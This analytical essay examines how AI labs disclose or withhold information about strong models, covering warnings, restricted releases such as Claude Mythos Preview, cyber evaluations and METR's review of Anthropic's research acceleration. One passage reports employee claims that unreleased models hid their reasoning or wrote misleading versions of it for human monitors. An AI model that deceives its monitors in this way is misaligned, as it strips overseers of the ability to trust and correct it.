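The value of *u* comes from the rival's payoffs. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way, it loses 3 by speeding up and another 3 from the added danger of rushing once someone has proved the hazard. It breaks even when it is 60% sure that the lab is advanced. Before it hears anything, it expects to lose by speeding up.

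Preparing a warning also takes effort, such as validating the finding and removing details that attackers could use. The lab's loss from this effort is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12, and the rival doesn't know the value. A lab warns if its gain exceeds this loss plus the expected loss from pursuit.

Suppose *b* is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, a third of labs with hazard evidence would warn, whether or not they were advanced. The rival would then be 70% sure that a warning came from an advanced lab, so it would want to speed up. If it always sped up, only 8% of the advanced labs with this evidence would warn, compared with 25% of the others. The rival would then be only 44% sure that a warning came from an advanced lab, so it would not want to speed up.

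The outcome lies between these extremes. When *q* is greater than *u*, a warning triggers pursuit with probability min(1, *b*/*b*†), where

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*).

With Ding's numbers, *b*† is 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, so the chance of pursuit is 4/6.6, or 61%. At that rate, 18% of advanced labs and 28% of the others warn, which leaves the rival exactly 60% sure and therefore indifferent. When *q* is below *u*, warnings never trigger pursuit.

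A real company would not decide at random whether to speed up, but Ding shows that the main results also hold if rivals differ in how much speeding up would cost them. Those with spare chips might speed up while others keep to their plans, and a lab that didn't know its rival's costs would still see the rival's response as a matter of chance.

The strongest labs are thus the most likely to keep quiet, which reverses the order in the unravelling argument, where the 90-point lab disclosed first. Two labs can have identical evidence and the same reporting cost of 3, yet the advanced one will stay silent because it has a more valuable lead to lose, while the other warns. The advanced lab's silence reveals little, because most silent labs have no hazard to report. Before any news, the rival puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 22%, and silence lowers this only to about 20%.

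All of this assumes that the rival can catch up. If it can't, it gains less from speeding up against an advanced lab than against an ordinary one, so evidence of progress discourages it. The strongest labs then have the most to gain from publicity, and labs again disclose in the order that unravelling predicts, strongest first. The leads measured so far are a few months long, which suggests that rivals speeding up is the greater worry for now. That could change if one lab automated its research and kept the method to itself.

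### When a true warning adds to the danger

Ding also calculates how warnings change the chance of an accident that would hurt both companies. In the numerical example, a warning lowers this chance by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk overall if fewer than 75% of them trigger pursuit. The last row of the table averages over all projects, and its changes are small because few projects produce a warning. The other rows cover only labs with evidence of a hazard.

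| | Gain from warning is 4 | Gain from warning is 7 | Gain is 4, with a confidential channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced labs that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other labs that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

When the reward is larger, labs give more warnings, and each one is more likely to make rivals speed up. At a reward of 7, every warning has this effect, and the industry would be safer if nobody could warn, even though all the warnings are true. An observer could easily miss this change, because the share of warnings that come from advanced labs rises only from 60% to 61% as the reward goes from 4 to 7.

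If a lab's only reason to warn is to reduce its own losses from an accident, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely, because the lab would not send a warning that it expected to increase the danger. This is no longer guaranteed when the lab also gets outside rewards for warning, which Ding says include publicity. If alarming announcements also attract customers, as Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" implied, a lab could profit from a true warning that makes everyone less safe.

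The right-hand column of the table lets labs tell defenders about the hazard without the rival finding out. About a third of the advanced labs that report now do so confidentially. An advanced lab gives up only 0.25 of its gain by reporting this way, so it will warn publicly only if its expected loss from pursuit is no more than that. Since it would lose 3 if pursued, the chance of pursuit has to fall to about 8%. If the rival pursued more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to pursue the labs that still warned publicly.

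This large improvement depends on Ding's assumption that labs collect the full outside reward, which is 3.25 of the gain of 4, even when they report confidentially. That could be true of a government payment but not of publicity. If only public warnings earned the 3.25, an advanced lab that reported confidentially would give up 3.5 to avoid an expected pursuit loss of 1.8, so no lab would use the channel and 61% of warnings would still trigger pursuit. The improvement also depends on the channel not leaking.

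Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The model gives reasons to expect strong labs to withhold more, but it can't show whether real rivals chase 61% of warnings or 1%.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

Ding's best-documented example of a lab reacting to news of progress comes from mathematics and does not involve a safety warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

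According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that two Millennium problems had been solved. It then set a new internal model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. About 100 copies of the model, working together as agents for some 50 hours, settled one of the easier questions, which was about the Euler equations, the version of Navier–Stokes for fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once.

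They had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean, and the company published the result on 8 September. The proof shows that a fluid pushed by a smooth force can break down. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

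The rumour that started this was false. OpenAI later traced it to a result by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which is not a Millennium problem. Although neither had announced anything, others still tried to catch up with them, and the leaked story made their result sound bigger than it was.

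Altman said that OpenAI had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI could show how strong its model was by matching the result, even if it wasn't first, and it said that it did not intend to claim the prize money. The rumour also suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind, which made the attempt look more worthwhile. In a simple patent race, such a rumour should discourage rivals, because only the first to solve the problem is rewarded.

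It is less clear that the rumour sped up OpenAI's research in the sense used in Ding's model, where a rival might bring a training run forward. OpenAI's model was already in training, and the company said the model's sudden improvement had also inspired the effort. Without the rumour, it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later. A few million dollars is also little for a company of OpenAI's size, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The episode shows how quickly a lab can redirect its computing power after hearing about a competitor, but not how much it would risk on such news.

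Buckmaster and Alpöge had checked their Euler proof in Lean by 22 August and planned to spend longer making it readable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they in turn brought their release forward after word of their progress leaked to OpenAI, and published about 12 hours before the company did. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Like the teams in the race models, they gave up quality for speed, although the Lean check meant they didn't have to give up correctness.

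The two sides still disagreed about what OpenAI had learned. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used several companies' models and kept their drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on that material and said he got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was public, and that the two proofs differed significantly. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whatever happened in this case, researchers who worry about such use of their data have a reason to keep their best unpublished ideas out of the labs' tools.

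### Code reds

Labs have reacted more strongly to products that were taking their users. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to work on AI products. Google announced Bard less than two months later.

OpenAI had its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days, but the company said it had been working on the model for months, so the memo can explain at most part of the timing.

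Ding makes the same point about research on safety warnings. Before researchers count a rival's action as pursuit, they have to compare it with what the rival was already planning. A week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI gave more cybersecurity specialists access to its own models. But OpenAI had been running that programme since February, and helping defenders is not the same as speeding up research. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

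Google and OpenAI also declared their code reds after a rival's release, when they could test the product and see how users responded. A more modest announcement would probably not have delayed their reaction for long. A lab that wants to avoid prompting rivals to speed up in this way would have to delay the release itself and lose sales. Cases in which news deters rivals are harder to document, because a lab that drops a project seldom says that a rival's news was the reason.

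## Announcing a model that the public cannot use

A restricted release lets a lab claim publicly that its model is very strong while choosing who can check the claim. Labs usually justify the restriction by saying that the model is dangerous, which also implies that it is strong.

OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper, some samples and a much smaller version, but held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers accused the company of creating hype. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the restriction much less effective by releasing their own replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the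 full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for a version half its size.

None of this shows that OpenAI's fear was insincere, since it had to decide whether to release GPT-2 before it could know if the fear was justified. But OpenAI had no commercial products in early 2019, so holding the model back cost it no sales. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from the restriction how seriously OpenAI took its warning. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it tried a similar approach in 2026 with far more money at stake.

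### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, after a data leak, Fortune revealed that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

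Anthropic gave outsiders access through Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got the model. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Everyone else got a 244-page model card, which, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

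Governments took the announcement seriously. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Glasswing prompted the White House to rethink its AI regulation policy. In June, the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's next Mythos-class models.

Outsiders could check very little at first. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details to keep them from attackers. Its researchers acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026), and they published hashes of some of their reports instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can practically write a different document that produces the same code. Once Anthropic publishes one of these reports, readers can use the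 hash to confirm that the report existed in April. Until then, they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days, counted from when it tells the software's maintainers about the flaw.

### Tests by outsiders and partners

The best early evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared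 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Three successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Luck could easily explain that rise, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, that the first version had failed to complete.

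OpenAI soon reached this level of ability too, releasing GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after the Mythos announcement. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had estimated in February that cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that it found both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread.

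Partners reported large gains too. Anthropic collected their results in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and judged the model's false-positive rate to be better than human testers'. The security company XBOW called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own benchmark.

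Anthropic chose which partners to quote, and many of them had received free usage. Mozilla's comparison may also reflect more effort or better tools the second time. Still, the partners' results point in the same direction as the British tests, and Mozilla had to fix the flaws it counted. The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quotes a person who thought Mythos was an improvement because it finds more with simpler instructions, but that the bigger problem was that organisations cannot process so many findings.

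One of Anthropic's results looked stronger than it was. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, a success rate of 72%. But the test environment lacked some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

### Small models and false alarms

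Many sceptics relied on an experiment by AISLE, a company with its own system for finding software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small or cheap models the part of the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the flaws Anthropic showcased. All eight found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of eight models fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder.

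The models had a much easier job than Mythos Preview, which had started from whole programs. A program that called every piece of code vulnerable would also have found the original FreeBSD flaw every time. At a reader's suggestion, Fort tested six of the models for false alarms by giving them the repaired code three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there.

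False alarms matter because most code has no serious flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are seriously flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives its users about 100 false alarms. If it wrongly flags two-thirds of the rest, they get more than 6,000. The rate on ordinary code should be lower than in Fort's test, because the repaired function closely resembled a flawed one, but even a low rate can make the real flaws hard to find among the false alarms.

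Fort says the experiment doesn't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own, but argues that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out false alarms, so the choice of model matters less. Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, offers some support for this. In one FreeBSD release cycle, AISLE and Anthropic each received public credit for three catalogued vulnerabilities. That is a small sample, and both companies may have had others they couldn't yet disclose.

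The experiment also provides little evidence about the model's ability to build exploits, which Anthropic's researchers named as a primary reason for the restricted release (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* compares finding a vulnerability to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and building an exploit to making a tool that opens it.

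### How many of the flaws were real

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in April that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools, according to press coverage collected by the institute. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that the model card's cybersecurity section gave no count of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that automated tools had run one flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem, but one example can't replace a comparison across whole programs.

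In April, Anthropic had reported only that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The May update covered more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high-severity or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

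Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. By then, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings of all severities, but only about a tenth had reached the maintainers of the affected software. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high-severity or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received five findings and confirmed one vulnerability.

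Withdrawals outnumbered fixes, which Garrity takes as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings are real. That comparison is probably too harsh, because rejecting a false report takes less time than fixing a real flaw. Withdrawals made up 9% of the ledger, close to Anthropic's reported error rate, though more may follow as maintainers work through the rest.

The evidence on severity is more damaging. If the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, the May figures would include about 3,000 serious flaws in open-source software by the maintainers' stricter standard. That would still support the claim of "thousands", but it is about half the total by Claude's own ratings.

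### Caution, publicity or too few chips

Anthropic said it restricted access so that defenders could repair important software before attackers could use models like Mythos. Its critics suspected that it wanted publicity. When he complained of "fear-based marketing", Sam Altman compared Anthropic to someone who threatens to drop a bomb on people and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Altman runs a competitor, and Anthropic was giving away the $100 million of usage rather than selling it. But independent critics made similar complaints. Khlaaf called the announcement "a marketing post", and the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" (Schneier, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

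Schneier also wrote that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's and XBOW's results suggest that it was, while the British tests don't settle the question because they mostly measure the ability to carry out attacks. Schneier had a stronger case when he complained that Anthropic asked people to trust data it wouldn't release.

The writer Cal Newport made the broadest case that Mythos was hype. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Mythos raised the score on a cybersecurity benchmark from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport considers solid incremental progress, though the same increase cut the failure rate by about half. Newport also listed two reports of small models reproducing Anthropic's findings, but a commenter pointed out that both described the same AISLE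 experiment.

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing less than two months after announcing Mythos, so investors were an obvious audience for publicity. But the company's revenue more than doubled that quarter, which gave investors a strong reason to pay more for its shares even if they ignored the model.

Other sceptics thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell the model widely. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes this suspicion growing as Anthropic's service became less reliable, although the company insisted safety was its only motive. According to AI Directory, Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand.

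These motives can coexist, but they predict different things:

| | Outside tests | How access widens | When it widens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caution | Confirm that the model is dangerous | Defenders first, with risky uses still blocked for the public | When safeguards improve |
| Publicity | Find less than the lab claimed | To everyone, once the restriction stops attracting attention | Around fundraising or a rival's launch |
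| Too few chips | No prediction | Through high prices and usage limits | When the lab gets more chips or a cheaper model |

### Whether forgone revenue proves sincerity

People who took Anthropic at its word had a reasonable reply to the charge that it was seeking publicity. The company was giving up a lot of revenue by not selling its best model, and it was unlikely to do that just for show. On this view, the restriction was a costly signal, like education in Spence's model.

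The reply depends on how much revenue Anthropic gave up. Suppose the publicity from a restricted release is worth $400 million, and a general release would earn an extra $1 billion over two months. A lab that doesn't believe its own warning would then lose $600 million by holding the model back, so outsiders who see a restricted release could conclude that the lab is probably sincere.

But a lab that is short of chips can serve the new model only by taking chips from its older ones. If the switch would earn only $200 million more, an insincere lab gains $200 million by holding the model back, so the restriction doesn't show that a lab is sincere. Holding the model back could also increase demand. If the wait adds $700 million to later sales, even an insincere lab with plenty of chips comes out $100 million ahead.

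Forgone revenue is an even worse signal of strength, because a lab with a weak model gives up fewer sales by keeping it off the market. In Spence's model, by contrast, the signal is more costly for weaker candidates.

Anthropic probably lost fewer sales by restricting Mythos than the demand for it would suggest. When Anthropic released its first public Mythos-class model on 9 June, it planned to remove the model from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). If Anthropic couldn't meet demand in June, it would probably have struggled in April too, with a model that cost customers more than twice as much. I know of no public figure for the lost sales, but they were probably too small for the restriction to prove much about Anthropic's motives.

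### How access widened

The June release was one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos for beneficial work in those fields. The table gives prices per million tokens of input and output.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Terms |
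| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview for defensive work, with free usage and then $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with risky requests blocked, at $10 and $50 |
| 9 June | Organisations that had the preview | Mythos 5, at the same price |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | Three tiers of access to models including Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | The public, and approved organisations | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, at $8 and $40 |

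Government restrictions interrupted this sequence for 18 days in June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back first, for organisations the government had approved.

The timing of the June release fits all three explanations. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. It released Fable 5 18 days later, and Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Nolan that the reason was "very much" the company's greater confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had been planning since April to try new safeguards on a less powerful model, so they may well have been nearly ready in May. But the release also came just over a week after the confidential filing, and its price suggests the model had become cheaper to run.

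A shortage of chips can't explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos, because Fable is the same model at the same price and should need about as much computing power. Caution explains the restriction well, since the public can use most of the model's abilities but not the ones Anthropic had warned about. But a company that cared mainly about its image could also keep the restriction without losing much, because it affects few sessions. Anthropic said that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without switching to its older Opus model, which answers the requests that Fable's safeguards block.

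One later decision is harder to explain as caution. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the British institute whose tests had supported the company's claims in April. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that comparable American organisations did get access, and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. The decision left outsiders with less evidence about a model they couldn't use, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny.

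I think Anthropic was probably sincere about the danger, and a shortage of chips meant it gave up little by being cautious. It must also have known that the announcement would attract attention. The outside tests confirmed that Mythos was a large advance in ability, which counts against the view that the announcement was mainly a publicity stunt, but they can't show how Anthropic weighed its motives.

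### OpenAI's programmes and the head start for partners

OpenAI has mostly restricted particular uses of its models rather than the models themselves. Its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions than ordinary users. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes a similar special access programme that offers a less restricted version of the model to vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences.

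This approach leaves less room for overstatement than Glasswing did. Anyone could use GPT-5 and test its general abilities, but only approved users could see how much more it would do without some of its safeguards. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement when it released Fable in June. But that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

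Restricted access can also help the chosen customers against their competitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page promises partners' defenders "a head start" over attackers. But the partners include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products. Their rivals outside the programme had to wait two months for Fable, which blocks much of the work they would want it for. Some may have waited six months for a chance to apply for Mythos.

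The real advantage was probably shorter, because those rivals could use GPT-5.5 from late April and apply to OpenAI's programme. Some of the benefit also spread beyond the partners, since everyone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs, including people who work for its competitors. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That help was more exclusive, because other banks could use the model only if Anthropic had chosen them too.

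## Keeping the strongest models and the evidence about them inside

A lab can also keep a model entirely to itself. Even when a lab does release a model, it usually deploys it internally first, because its own engineers are its easiest testers. *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of Anthropic engineers' output that marks two dates for Claude Mythos Preview, first for internal access and then for the release to partners. The lab decides how long this gap lasts and how much it tells outsiders in the meantime.

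### What a lab gains by saying nothing

The largest gain from keeping a strong model internal is probably faster research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a test Anthropic gives each new model, which is to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because researchers also have to choose ideas and wait for experiments to finish.

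Cotra estimates the effect on researchers by working backwards from the lab's overall progress. Suppose models improve twice as fast as before, although training compute grows no faster. If compute used to supply 40% of the progress and better methods the other 60%, methods must now improve about 2.7 times as fast. Finding methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about seven times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

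Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But people judge their own speed-up badly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic warns that its figure of eight times as much code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

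Secrecy helps a lab keep this advantage for longer, because rivals can't distil a model whose outputs never leave the company. Suppose a new model raises a lab's progress from 1 point a month to 4, and rivals need four months to match a model they can use but six to match one they have never seen. Secrecy then gains the lab 6 points, 3 for each extra month. Secrecy also leaves rivals with no result to chase. Even a rumour about Anthropic was enough to get OpenAI's agents working on the Millennium problems.

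### What brings a model into the open

A model that nobody outside the lab can use earns no revenue directly. The lab in the earlier example made an extra $1 billion for each month it had the best model on the market, so keeping that model inside for four months could cost it $4 billion. It would hold the model back only if it expected the faster research to be worth more, or thought a release was too dangerous. A lab also can't impress investors or recruits with a model they have never heard of.

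Discoveries let a lab get some credit for a strong model without giving anyone access to it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders could check the proof, but rivals had no other output to study, which suits a lab very well if it wants to look strong without being copied.

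Employees can also reveal a model's existence. Mills reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills's sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Mills also reported that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

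OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company disputed in its reply that stronger models existed.

The report rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Readers can't tell how many worked at each company or had used the models themselves. Employees who want their company to slow down have a reason to emphasise how powerful its models are, and employees who own shares may benefit if investors believe the models are powerful. The companies' own publications in November and December confirm that both have unreleased models and that Anthropic's latest is clearly stronger than anything it sells, but they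 don't confirm that these models are impossible to control.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence about a lab's internal progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

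METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
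| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure was lower with all developers included, which METR suggested may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

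Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's scores for unreleased internal models rule that out, but they don't show how much of the change was a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted quite well.

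All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's best models have nearly reached the top score on many of the benchmarks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

### Withholding and understatement

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This was withholding rather than understatement, because METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It would have been understatement if Anthropic had withheld the evidence and told the public that its research was speeding up by only 20%.

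Anthropic's August risk report, which METR examined in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains a sentence that comes closer to understatement. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

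The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it did not clearly understate the speed-up, but it sounded more certain than the company was. A reader could easily have imagined a speed-up factor of 1.3, and Anthropic's private report gave little support for a number that low.

Anthropic defended the redactions in a letter to a British parliamentary committee that had asked about them. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

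The commercial argument is plausible, because a rival that learned which stage of training had improved most at Anthropic, and what was holding the rest back, could reassign its own chips and researchers accordingly. But evidence that would help a rival might also alarm regulators, and outsiders can't tell which consequence Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic could have shown the committee the evidence in confidence, as Ding's model suggests for hazard warnings, but it would have had to trust the committee not to leak it.

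Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. It depends on labs for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Mowshowitz mentions that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The team changed their minds after seeing private evidence, which is some reason to believe that the redacted material supported the published estimate, but it doesn't show how strongly.

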